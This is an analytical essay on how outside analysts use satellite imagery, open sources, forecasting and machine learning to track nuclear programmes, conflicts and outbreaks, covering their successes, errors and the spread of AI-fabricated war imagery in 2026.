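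Five years later, outsiders still cannot tell whether China has loaded the silos. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them. *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) says that Korda's team had not found enough evidence to corroborate this, and that the Pentagon may have relied on spies or intercepted communications. Kristensen and colleagues searched several types of images from several companies and saw no widespread loading. The silos may still be full, since crews could have loaded them when no commercial satellite was imaging the site.

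Secret intelligence has also helped outsiders interpret what they saw. In the spring of 2024 the federation's analysts noticed new covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, too low for crews to load missiles under them. Bloomberg had reported in January that, according to American intelligence, corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work. The analysts concluded that the crews were probably repairing the lids, which they could not have inferred from the images alone.

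The outsiders' estimate of the whole arsenal is less independent of the Pentagon's than it looks. Kristensen and colleagues put the total at about 620 warheads, close to the Pentagon's "low 600s". But they explain that the forces they can observe reach that total only if they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence for either. Kristensen and colleagues also warn of an echo chamber, in which governments and outsiders build on each other's numbers without readers noticing.

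Outsiders can count warheads well when a government is more open. In 2010 Kristensen and Robert Norris estimated the American stockpile at 5,100 warheads. Just before they published, the Obama administration disclosed that it was 5,113. Kristensen and Norris could use budget documents, treaty data and freedom-of-information requests, most of which have no useful Chinese equivalent. Access to secrets does not guarantee a good forecast. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 460 warheads by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for that year was in the low 200s.

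Intentions are even harder to infer. When the federation announced the Hami field, it listed nine possible reasons for the construction, from protecting missiles against a first strike to national prestige, and thought several had probably played a part. The New York Times added that the silos might be a costly negotiating ploy. The fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, a location that would equally suit a country worried about surviving an attack and one that wanted a larger strike force.

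The silo case therefore supports the claim that outside analysts can find and identify large objects. It gives much less support to their estimates of what those objects contain, and very little to their accounts of what leaders intend.

### Natanz, flight MH17 and a basement in Tehran

Outside analysts have had some well-known successes in identifying particular objects. On July 2, 2020, Iran announced an incident at an industrial shed at its Natanz nuclear site and released a photograph of a damaged building. The researchers David Albright and Fabian Hinz compared the photograph with satellite images and identified the building as a workshop for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Three days later an Iranian official confirmed this and admitted significant damage. The images did not show who or what had caused the explosion that damaged the building.

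A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on July 17, 2014, and killed all 298 people on board. Bellingcat traced the launcher through photographs and videos posted online. Its investigators used landmarks to locate the launcher along its route, and matched its markings to those on a vehicle that witnesses had filmed in a Russian military convoy weeks earlier. In November 2014 they linked the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. A Dutch-led team of criminal investigators reached the same conclusion in May 2018.

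Outsiders can also disprove a claim, as Lewis's team did in less than a week in 2015. An Iranian opposition group that wanted to derail the nuclear agreement with Iran claimed that a company called Maritan was hiding a nuclear facility in the basement of its Tehran office. The team found no construction at the site in the relevant period and no sign of the ventilation or electrical equipment that enrichment needs. A 3D model showed that the space was too small for the machinery. The group's photograph of a lead door, supposedly proof of radioactive material, came from a commercial website. The team also found a man who had visited the office and learned from him that Maritan regularly brought foreign contractors there.

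### The estimate of 3,000 warheads

The best-known error in the field also began with real objects, the tunnels that China's missile forces had dug. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist who taught at Georgetown University, had his students study them. Politico's *Meet the Nuclear Sleuths Shaking Up U.S. Spycraft* recounts that the students used commercial images, blogs, military journals and even a fictional Chinese television drama. They concluded that the tunnels probably hid 3,000 nuclear weapons, about ten times other estimates. The Washington Post featured the findings, senior Pentagon officials passed them around and Congress held a hearing.

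The existence of the tunnels was not in doubt. Kulacki points out in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* (2011) that most of the students' material concerned the tunnels, and only a small part of the work concerned the number of warheads. The warhead estimate had a much weaker basis. Lewis wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011) that all of Karber's sources on China's production of nuclear material went back to a single mid-1990s post by an internet troll on the discussion network Usenet. He added that China did not have enough plutonium for 3,000 warheads, however long its tunnels were.

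Karber also treated the size of the tunnel network as a clue to the size of the arsenal, asking why China would need so many tunnels for only 300 or so warheads. But a country that fears a first strike has good reason to build many more hiding places than weapons. A Carnegie Endowment (2011) commentary suggested that the answer lay in America's own experience in the late 1970s, when many Americans feared their country was becoming vulnerable to Soviet missiles. The MX plan from the same period called for 4,600 shelters, and anyone who assumed a missile in each would have overestimated the force by a factor of 23.

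Some of the sites were doubtful too. In a rebuttal for the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen laid the outline of a missile launcher over an image of one facility and showed that the launcher would have trouble turning on the roads there. He thought the place looked more like a munitions depot.

Other outsiders corrected Karber quickly. The Washington Post published its story on November 29, and Kristensen, Lewis and Kulacki had all replied by December 8. An American official told reporters that there was "no change in our assessment", according to Seed Daily's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force*. But the corrections spread less widely than the claim. The Post refused to print Lewis's letter about the plutonium. The following August the head of Strategic Command, General Robert Kehler, rejected the high estimates in an interview. The Federation of American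 Scientists' *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal* welcomed his statement because such figures were at risk of becoming "facts" on the internet.

### The wrong men in Boston

Outside analysts can also misidentify people. After the Boston Marathon bombing, Reddit users looked for the bombers by searching photographs of the crowd for people with suspicious bags. On April 18, 2013, three days after the attack, the New York Post's front page showed two innocent men with bags whom people online had also singled out. That night users accused a missing university student, and some journalists repeated his name. By the next morning the authorities had identified the bombers as two brothers whom the online searchers had not named.

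The searchers relied on bags, which many people carry to a marathon. If 5,000 people had carried one that day and two of them were the bombers, knowing only that someone carried a bag would have implied a 1 in 2,500 chance that the person was a bomber. A desert grid of 120 identical domes is rare, so it is much stronger evidence of something unusual. Bellingcat also worked from strangers' photographs, but the launcher had marks that distinguished it from others of its type.

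Amateurs make similar mistakes with satellite images. Zegart lists cases in which they mistook a road for a railway, a livestock pen for an Indian nuclear test site, and the round foundation of a hotel for the start of a secret nuclear facility. In each case the shape fit more than one kind of object, and the analyst did not know enough about real nuclear sites to tell the difference. So outsiders can reliably identify an object only when it has rare features and they have a confirmed example to compare it with.

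### How fast errors are corrected, and how many stay hidden

Lewis's team took a week to check the Maritan claim, and Karber's critics took about nine days to check his. That is fast enough for a missile field that takes years to build, although a false number can reach Congress before anyone corrects it. It is much too slow for a manhunt. In Boston, the worst accusation lasted only a few hours, but it still hurt the family of the person accused.

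Outside analysts' mistakes may never be corrected. Zegart observes in *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* that none of these analysts gets fired for a mistake, and that no rule requires training or quality control. Korda says that most of them, including him, taught themselves. His federation has run a training course since 2025, but its first session had only just over two dozen participants. He also expects faked and manipulated satellite images to make checking harder. Readers do not always judge findings on the evidence either. Lewis found that some people rejected the silo discovery because they disliked it, while others accepted it because they distrusted China.

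The known cases are also a selected sample. Each became known because someone published a claim that someone else later confirmed or refuted, and searches that find nothing rarely make the news. Zegart counts groups, not claims, so her survey cannot be used to calculate an error rate. That would require a list of everything the groups had asserted, with the false positives marked, and some way to learn what they had missed.

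The successes also tend to involve things that are easy to see. Lewis said that China had made no effort to camouflage the Yumen field, and The New York Times described the silos as "clearly being built to be discovered". Other governments may learn to hide better. A researcher worked out the size of a North Korean nuclear device from objects in the room where it was photographed, and the next such picture showed an otherwise empty room. Zegart notes that nobody outside North Korea knows whether his work was the reason.

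Even the silo discovery was late. The first shelters at Yumen went up between March and October 2020, but outsiders did not notice the field until June 2021, about fifteen months after construction began. In *Why the Experts Missed China's Nuclear Expansion*, Eveleth and Panda (2026) discuss why so many specialists did not foresee the build-up. They had long assumed China would keep a small arsenal, and they saw nothing in images of empty desert to make them doubt it.

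## Whether public findings produce warnings that are heeded

A true finding prevents a surprise only if someone with the power to act believes it in time. The orthodox school doubts that more findings would help much with this. Its argument, which Betts made in 1978 and restated in 2007, runs roughly as follows:

1. Before most major surprises, the government already holds accurate signs of what is coming.
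2. The signs are ambiguous and arrive among many others that point elsewhere, so analysts hedge.
3. Leaders resolve the ambiguity with what they already believe, and often dismiss a correct estimate that contradicts it.
4. Remedies for these faults fade or create new errors.

Therefore some failures are inevitable, and a government that collects more evidence will still suffer them.

In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) calls it a paradox that intelligence failures are inevitable even though accurate signals always precede them. If accurate signals do always come first, outside monitors mostly add to information that already contains the answer.

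The argument depends most on its third premise. According to Trujillo's *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (2012), Betts thought warnings most commonly fail because they get lost between analysts and leaders, but he considered preconceptions the more serious problem. Leaders could learn to notice their own biases, but most have neither the time nor the interest. Giving them competing analyses may not help either, because they can pick the one that suits their policy.

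A case from Wirtz's article, reproduced on the blog Talentcel and Narcissism Research, shows that policymakers may not act on a warning. In July 1990 Charles Allen, the American intelligence officer responsible for warning, issued a "warning of war" memorandum about Iraq. On July 26, a week before Iraq invaded Kuwait, he took satellite images of the Iraqi build-up to the National Security Council. The Bush administration took no pre-emptive action. The same images would probably have had no more effect if a university team had presented them.

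Reformists can accept that some failures are inevitable and still question how many are. Betts conceded, in a passage Trujillo quotes, that "marginal reforms may reduce the probability of error". He differs from Zegart on how much reform to attempt. According to a Federation of American Scientists (2007) summary of his book *Enemies of Intelligence*, he thought improving one part of an intelligence system damages others, so prudent reformers should make small changes.

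The third premise also applies only to warnings that reach a leader, and the names of two of the September 11 hijackers never did. Trujillo defends Betts by pointing out that Clinton and Bush both understood that bin Laden was dangerous. Bush's daily intelligence brief of August 6, 2001 warned of a likely attack, but his cabinet did not meet to consider a draft policy on al-Qaeda until September 4. The delay is good evidence that the administration was slow, but a more alarmed president would still not have known whom to look for, and the FBI did not need his permission to search for al-Mihdhar.

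Zegart notes that agencies can share open-source information with each other and with the public without exposing a secret source, so it is less likely to stay within a single agency.

### What the silo discovery changed

A finding can inform the public, inform the government, or serve as a warning that changes a decision, and it can do any one of these without the others. A newspaper may report something intelligence agencies have known for years. Even a finding the government already has may change a decision if allies or voters see it and demand a response.

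The Chinese silo fields were certainly new to the public, as CNAS's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China’s missile program* (2021) points out in its title. It is less clear whether they were new to the American government, despite Strategic Command's comment that it had been saying so all along.

General John Hyten, who led Strategic Command from 2016 to 2019, supported that claim in September 2021. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China’s Expedited ICBM Program Has Been a Top US Secret*, he said he had watched China's missile build-up in those years, but "in very classified channels". He cannot have meant the Yumen field, because construction there began in March 2020. From 2018, the Pentagon had told Congress that China seemed to be considering silos for a new missile. This shows that it expected silos, but not that it knew about these fields.

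For the third field, the government's lead over outsiders may have been short. On August 12, 2021, The Washington Times (2021), citing Pentagon officials, reported that American intelligence agencies had identified it "in the past several weeks". An Air Force researcher publicized it the same day using free European satellite images. Officials also have an incentive to say they already knew, because admitting surprise invites blame, and outsiders cannot check the claim without the classified record.

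There is little evidence that the discovery changed a major decision. General Charles Brown, the head of the Air Force, said the revelations helped validate the service's case for a new missile, a new bomber and a new cruise missile, but the Air Force already wanted all three. The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking For More Chinese Missile* reports that the discoveries seemed to have persuaded some people who had doubted the Pentagon's estimates. Admiral Richard urged the amateurs to keep looking. Their findings were useful to him because officials could now discuss in public what they previously could not.

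The discovery may have suited China as well. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025) mentions speculation that China meant outsiders to find the Xinjiang field, since it lies near a "re-education" camp that was already under international scrutiny. If so, the analysts helped Beijing send its message. However, China did not openly claim the silos. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021) reports that China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the situation, while the editor of a state-owned newspaper accused American institutions of hyping the reports to pressure China.

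### Ukraine, February 2022

Outside analysts closely followed Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine. On February 19, 2022, five days before the invasion, a book review in Diplomatic Courier described how people on Twitter and elsewhere were identifying Russian tanks, artillery and ships and tracking their movement to the border by road and rail. The American and British governments were also releasing their own intelligence, including claims that Russia planned to stage a pretext for war.

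But the build-up did not show what Russia would do. Rovner describes some doubters who expected only a limited incursion and others who thought Putin wanted to frighten the West into concessions. NATO intelligence briefings reportedly helped persuade French and German officials, but only on the eve of the war. In late January, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky complained publicly that Western warnings were causing panic.

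Outsiders did produce one precise warning. In the early hours of February 24, Lewis's team in California noticed a traffic jam on Google Maps on the road from the Russian city of Belgorod to the Ukrainian border. A radar image had already shown them an armoured unit nearby, so they concluded that it was moving. They were right, and they posted the finding before Putin announced the invasion, but governments had little time left to use it.

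The American disclosures had a clearer effect. The Foreign Affairs essay credits them with helping Washington rally its allies and coordinate sanctions quickly, though they did not stop the invasion. The disclosures were secret intelligence that the government chose to publish, so the credit belongs mainly to the agencies. The open images probably helped, because allies and journalists could check for themselves that the troops were there.

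Ukraine is also a weak test of whether public findings can change a leader's mind. Biden had called Putin a killer a year earlier, so he was ready to believe warnings about him. Rovner points out that a better test would be a case where public intelligence contradicts what policymakers expect.

### Israel, October 2023

Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023 comes closer to testing whether public findings produce warnings that are heeded. Its fighters killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Less than a month earlier, Hamas had posted a video of its fighters blasting through a replica of the border gate and storming a mock Israeli town. The Associated Press reviewed more than 100 Hamas videos and reported after the attack that the group had practised in plain sight.

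Israel had much better secret evidence. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained a Hamas battle plan of about 40 pages more than a year before the October 7 attack. The plan described a rocket barrage, drones to disable the border's cameras and automated guns, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her analysis but thought the scenario was beyond Hamas's abilities.

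*Strategic Blindness*, an essay on why leaders fail to use intelligence, says that Israel's political and military leaders discussed plausible worst cases but could not believe Hamas would carry out its plans. It adds that leaders may hesitate to act first because others might blame them for provoking the attack. The Times, however, said it was unclear whether Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had seen the plan. If he had not, a failure to pass on the warning was also partly to blame, as reformists would expect. But the officers who did see the plan dismissed it because of what they believed about Hamas, which is the error Betts described.

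This case counts against the argument for relying on outsiders. An analyst with only the propaganda videos would have had weaker evidence than the intelligence officer who had the plan. Armed groups also film exercises to frighten opponents and attract recruits, so the videos alone did not imply an attack.

### The first reports of COVID-19

Open sources provided early warning of the COVID-19 pandemic. On December 30, 2019, notices from the health commission in Wuhan, China, about an unexplained pneumonia leaked onto Chinese social media. Late that night in the United States, ProMED, an email and web service on which specialists report outbreaks, published a request for more information. BlueDot, a Toronto company whose software scans news reports for signs of disease, warned its clients on December 31. It then used airline data to predict that the disease would next reach cities including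 Bangkok and Tokyo.

According to the World Health Organization's (WHO) timeline, its system for monitoring open sources picked up the ProMED report on December 31, the same day its China office found a public statement by the Wuhan commission. The WHO asked China for more information the next day. The alert was new to the public and many governments, but health officials in Wuhan already knew about the cases.

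Taiwan acted on open information at once. In the early hours of December 31, a senior official at its disease control agency saw warnings from Wuhan shared on a popular Taiwanese web forum. Officials began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan that day. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until January 30, and the United States announced restrictions on travellers from China a day later.

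Taiwan's response shows that a public finding can change a decision within hours. Its officials had reason to take the post seriously, because the SARS outbreak of 2003 had also begun in mainland China and killed people in Taiwan. Other governments were less prepared to believe that a few dozen pneumonia cases mattered.

The first alerts described an unexplained cluster of cases and did not forecast a pandemic. ProMED publishes many reports about outbreaks that never spread far, and Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm that the disease passed between people until January 20. A government that closed its borders after every ProMED post would soon stop doing so, which is the false-alarm problem Betts described. Taiwan avoided this problem because inspecting a few flights required few resources, and it could take stronger measures as it learned more.

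### Forecasters without secrets

These cases don't show whether access to secrets generally makes people better at predicting events. IARPA, an American government research agency, collected evidence on this in a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team, the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a particular leader would lose office by a certain date. Meanwhile, intelligence analysts with security clearances bet on many of the same questions in a classified prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

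The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, on which lower scores are better. In its simplest form it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event happens, a forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25.

In November 2013 David Ignatius reported in The Washington Post that the project's top forecasters had outperformed the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data by about 30 percent. Tetlock and Dan Gardner repeated the claim in their book *Superforecasting* (2015), and it became the tournament's best-known result. It sounds as if talented amateurs had beaten professionals who could read intercepted messages.

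A later comparison by Goldstein, Hartman and colleagues is less dramatic. The project's best method did beat the classified market, but that method was a formula for combining many people's forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100 percent. Pushing it outwards makes sense when forecasters know different things, because if several people independently say 70 percent, their combined evidence may justify a higher figure. One common version squares the odds, which turns 70 percent into about 84 percent (0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84).

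The project also ran its own prediction market. Comparing that market with the classified one is fairer because both groups used a similar method. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin concluded in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that the two markets performed about equally well. Much of the project's supposed advantage therefore came from how it combined its forecasts. The classified market also seems to have had little trading, which makes prices less accurate, and its prices were not the agencies' official assessments.

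Rough equality is still impressive for people without clearances, and it suggests that secrets add less than one might expect on questions of this type. But the tournament could only use questions that someone had already thought to ask and that would have a clear answer by a deadline. The orthodox school worries about events that nobody asks about or that everyone considers unlikely. Forecasters can score well on average over hundreds of ordinary questions and still miss the one that matters. Betts accepted that experts usually predict better than people who know less, but thought unusual situations could be an exception.

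The tournament did not test whether leaders listen to accurate forecasts. The intelligence agencies' own experience is discouraging, because they ran a classified prediction market for about ten years and closed it in 2020 without making it a regular part of their reporting.

### When publicity makes compromise harder

A public finding can also make a good decision harder. In Zegart's example, President Kennedy might not have dared to make the secret deal over American missiles in Turkey in 1962 if satellite images had been public. Officially, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* describes how Robert Kennedy agreed to the secret part with the Soviet ambassador on October 27.

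It is not obvious how the images would have had this effect. Kennedy announced the Soviet missiles on television on October 22, five days before the deal, so the public already knew about them. Images could have shown American missiles leaving Turkey the following year, but the United States did not hide their removal. It hid the fact that the removal was part of a bargain, which images could not have shown.

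Kennedy may also have been willing to bear the political consequences. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said decades later that Kennedy had prepared a fallback on the night of October 27. In Rusk's account, which the National Security Archive quotes, a former United Nations official stood ready to ask the UN secretary-general to propose the missile trade publicly, so that Kennedy could accept it. Kennedy never had to use the plan, so nobody knows whether he would have gone through with it.

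Zegart's point is more convincing for the first week of the crisis. Kennedy learned of the missiles on October 16 and had six days to consider his response before telling the public. Many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike, and the group moved towards a naval blockade only after days of argument. If a university team had published the images on October 16, Kennedy would have faced demands for action while an air strike was still the leading option. Commercial satellites now make such early disclosure much more likely.

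Rovner saw a similar difficulty in ending the war in Ukraine. He expected any settlement to require concessions that Ukrainian and American leaders would struggle to defend in public, especially after Biden had called Putin a war criminal, so he thought intelligence agencies might help open secret talks.

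## Machine learning in open-source analysis

Outside analysts usually have more material than they can examine. Machine learning, in which a program learns to recognize patterns from examples, can examine some of it for them. Analysts use it to find candidate sites in satellite images, flag changes between images, translate documents, work out where a photograph was taken, and sort collections of text that are too large to read. These tools speed up outsiders' work, but they produce errors in large numbers, and similar technology now lets anyone fabricate the kinds of images that outsiders rely on.

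### The search for missile sites in southeastern China

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2017 test at the University of Missouri that measured how much time a program could save in finding such sites. The search covered about 94,000 square kilometres of land near Taiwan, an area slightly larger than Portugal, which contained 16 sites for missiles that shoot down aircraft. These sites are easy to recognize from above because they usually have four to six launch pads arranged in a ring or half-ring.

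Three students, each with several hundred hours of experience with satellite images, first searched the area by eye. They took 60 hours on average. The slowest took 77 hours and found 15 of the 16 sites with no false positives, while the other two found 14 and 12. At the average pace, one person would need almost fifty working years to search all the land on Earth once.

The team then used ResNet-101, a 101-layer neural network already trained to recognize objects in everyday photographs. To train it to recognize missile sites, they had only 94 images of Chinese sites outside the search area, which they rotated, flipped and shifted to make nearly 900,000 variants. The trained network classified 98.2 percent of test images correctly. When the team ran it on 19.7 million overlapping squares of the search area, it flagged 9,278, and merging neighbouring flags left 2,079 places to check.

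Four people who had never analysed satellite images reviewed these places, accepting or rejecting each one with a keystroke. They took 42 minutes on average and, like the experienced students, scored about 90 percent on the F1 measure, which combines the share of real sites found with the share of claimed finds that are real. After adjusting for a small area the network did not process, Marcum and colleagues calculated that the assisted search was 81 times faster.

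That figure includes only human time. The computer took about 23 hours to prepare and train the network and about 13 more to run it on the search area, but a team can reuse the trained network elsewhere in China.

The assisted search also missed a site that all three students had found by eye. The network had detected it with 99.999 percent confidence, but the merging step discarded it because the network had not flagged any neighbouring square. The reviewers never saw the site, so they could not correct the mistake.

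### Why most alerts are false

Only 15 of the 2,079 places the network flagged were real missile sites. The network was accurate, but missile sites are so rare that even a tiny error rate produced far more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose an analyst uses a machine-learning program to search one million image tiles, 20 of which contain a secret site. The program detects 95 percent of real sites and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other tiles. It will find 19 sites (0.95 × 20) and raise about 1,000 false alarms (0.001 × 999,980). Only 19 of its 1,019 alerts, or 1.9 percent, are real.

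A second check can greatly increase the share of alerts that are real. Suppose the analyst orders a radar image of every flagged tile, and radar confirms 90 percent of the real sites and 5 percent of the false alarms. About 17 real sites and 50 false alarms remain, so a quarter of the remaining alerts are real.

Human review can do even better if the object is distinctive. The four novices in Missouri each saw 15 real sites. Together they recognized 55 of the 60 and made three false identifications in more than 8,000 opportunities. The table applies those rates to the same million tiles.

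| Checks | Real sites left | False alarms left | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Program, then radar | 17 | 50 | 25% |
| Program, then human review | 17 | fewer than 1 | 98% |
| Program, then radar, if half the false alarms always fool the radar too | 17 | 525 | 3% |

The last row shows why the second check must be independent, meaning that it makes mistakes for different reasons than the first. If the program mistakes round water tanks for silos, a radar image of a round tank may not help much. Each check also rejects some real sites. The result for human reviewers is probably optimistic for most other targets, because few have a ring of launch pads and reviewers tire after seeing thousands of false alarms.

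Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, tried to reduce the number of false alarms that a person would have to review. They calculated that a detector with 99 percent accuracy could make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres of sharp imagery. In the same part of China, a newer network found all 16 sites but raised 338 false alarms. Adding separate detectors for the parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, cut the false alarms to 39 while still finding every site. This raised the share of alerts that were real from 4.5 to 29 percent. A stricter method left only 11 false alarms but missed one site. The team tried more than 200 combinations of methods on the same 16 sites, so the best results may be partly due to luck.

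### Asking a language model about a satellite image

The Missouri network could recognize only one kind of object. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can answer questions about almost anything in a picture, so a small team can use one without collecting examples or training a network.

Machine learning models have had mixed results on satellite images. *OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 28 kinds of task. The models did well on some questions about a whole scene, but struggled to locate objects precisely, reason about changes over time and match radar images with ordinary ones. On some tasks, they scored about as well when given only the text. An analyst who asks whether an image shows a missile silo might therefore get an answer based more on the question than on the image.

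Dating construction is also difficult for these models. *GeoChrono* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on more than 17,000 questions about series of satellite images of American cities, such as when a building first appeared at a given spot. Human experts answered 92 percent correctly, and the best commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 57 percent. On questions that required listing, in order, everything that had occupied a spot, Gemini scored 25 percent. Analysts of the Yumen silos faced a similar dating problem when they had to use older images to work out when construction began.

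Li and colleagues also built a specialized model that scored 78 percent. They trained it on about 105,000 questions generated in largely the same way as the test questions, which probably accounts for some of its lead. Companies have since released stronger general models, so the scores may understate what is now possible.

### Locating photographs

Language models are much better at recognizing where a ground-level photograph was taken. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao et al., 2026) compared them with three champions of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Google Street View scene is. The champions named the right country 90 to 97 percent of the time, and the best models 88 to 91 percent.

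Investigators often already know the country or city and need the exact spot. Newer models are useful for this too. In one set of tests in *From Pixels to Places* (2025), OpenAI's o3 identified the right city for 61 percent of photographs, with a median error of 0.9 kilometres. It cost about one cent per photograph. In an earlier test, Bellingcat told the chatbots Bing and Bard the city and asked for coordinates. According to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, both needed a lot of prompting to produce even a half-satisfactory answer.

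Progress in geolocation has been uneven. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes how Bellingcat tested models on its staff's holiday photographs in the summer of 2025. Google's AI Mode did best, while the new GPT-5 did worse than an older OpenAI model that the company had just withdrawn. One photograph showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel on the Dutch coast at Noordwijk. Many older models named a different Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, and the more advanced versions of GPT-5 placed it on a beach in France. Most models confidently gave a wrong answer at some point.

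A model's wrong answers are less harmful if an investigator can check them. Finding an unknown street may take days, but comparing a suggested street with satellite images may take only minutes. So a model that is right half the time can still save a lot of work, provided someone checks its suggestions.

The model's explanation is a poor substitute for that check. Talreja and colleagues asked the champions to write down the clues they had used, then scored the models' explanations against theirs. The champions' explanations averaged 57 out of 100 when compared with each other, while the best model's scored 44. Models tended to name a place first and then justify it, sometimes with details that were not in the picture. Some small models that anyone can download did little better than a language model that was given the location but not the photograph.

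Photographs from wars are probably harder to geolocate than holiday pictures or Street View scenes. *A Decade of PhotoMappers* (2026), a study of disaster photographs, points out that smoke, debris and damaged buildings can hide the usual clues, and the same is true after an air strike. The region also matters. In *Where on Earth?* (2025), which tested 13 models with access to web search, models scored up to 42.7 percent higher in some regions than in others. Web search did not reliably help when a picture contained few clues.

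Verifying a news photograph includes establishing where it was taken, when and by whom. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, the AI search tool Perplexity Pro identified all three correctly for only one of ten pictures.

### Translating and sorting text

Translation software lets analysts skim newspapers, procurement notices and social media posts in languages they cannot read. They can then ask a fluent speaker to check only the passages that matter. This check is still necessary because a small error in a technical term can change what a document implies about a weapon.

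Programs can also sort documents by subject or pick out those that mention a particular factory, much as BlueDot's software picked out reports of disease. Researchers have since used language models to search public posts for examples of AI systems misbehaving. As with rare objects, if only 20 documents in a million matter, even an accurate filter will return mostly irrelevant ones.

Machine learning lets analysts read sources faster, but it does not make those sources more reliable. Karber's students overestimated China's nuclear arsenal partly because several of their sources repeated one post by an internet troll. A program that collected more copies of that post would have made the claim look better supported, unless it also traced the copies to their origin.

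### Fabricated images in the 2026 Iran war

The US-Israeli war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, showed how easily people can now produce false evidence. The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. In *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*, Dale (2026) describes a video presented as security footage of explosions at Iranian military sites. Three of its clips appeared to be AI-generated, and a fourth was real but from the year before.

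The Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" satellite images that supposedly showed the destruction of an American radar in Qatar. Researchers found that someone had used AI to alter a 2025 Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain, according to The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. One clue was a row of cars parked in the same positions in the real and altered images. Another fake image supposedly showed that an air strike had hit only a painted outline of an aircraft, but the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish.

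An event shown in a fake image may still have happened. Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* cites a Financial Times analysis that found damage to the American radar system in genuine images from Planet. The newspaper that published the fake picture was therefore at least partly right about the damage. An analyst who stopped after exposing the picture might have wrongly concluded that the radar was undamaged.

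Some fakes also got past professional editors. Der Spiegel removed several pictures, very likely AI-generated, from its coverage of Iran. They came from the agency SalamPix and reached German image databases through a French agency. Newsrooms often treat a picture from an established supplier as already checked, so one careless supplier can mislead many of them at once.

Fabrication also makes real evidence easier to dismiss. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that generative AI lets every side in a war cast lasting doubt on documented events. After American strikes hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on February 28, a post blaming a failed Iranian launch received more than 750,000 views. GeoConfirmed, an online verification group, worked out where the available footage had been filmed and rejected the claim.

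Checking an image now takes much more work than faking one. A convincing fake may take a few minutes to make, whereas an analyst may have to find the original image, identify the location and obtain an independent picture from the right day. The New York Times counted 110 fakes, or about eight a day. If each took three hours to check, the work would occupy three people full-time, and genuine images that people wrongly suspected would add to it. Anyone can also use older tricks. In October 2026 Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’ includes fake and old* (2026) exposed a video that combined fabricated scenes with real clips from Lebanon and Gaza.

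Automatic detection helps with only some of these cases. AFP detected an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI tools, but software from other companies may not add one, so an image without a watermark could still be AI-generated. The most reliable check on a suspicious satellite image is a genuine one of the same place. The satellite company Vantor used its own images to help show that pictures of a burning airport terminal in Niger were false. Outsiders could not always make this comparison during the Iran war, because Planet delayed releasing its images of the region by two weeks.

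### Who gains more from these tools

Nobody appears to have measured whether intelligence agencies or outside teams benefit more from machine learning. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Chris Moore, a defence consultant and retired British air vice-marshal, argued that the tools have spread a kind of expert analysis that "used to be the preserve of high-end military analysts".

The Missouri study supports him where labour is the main obstacle. An agency with hundreds of trained analysts could already search southeastern China, but a university team with four novices could not have done so in an afternoon without machine learning. The team also started from an open list of missile sites and did not need secret images to train its network. Small teams therefore probably gain more from it than large agencies, relative to what each could do before.

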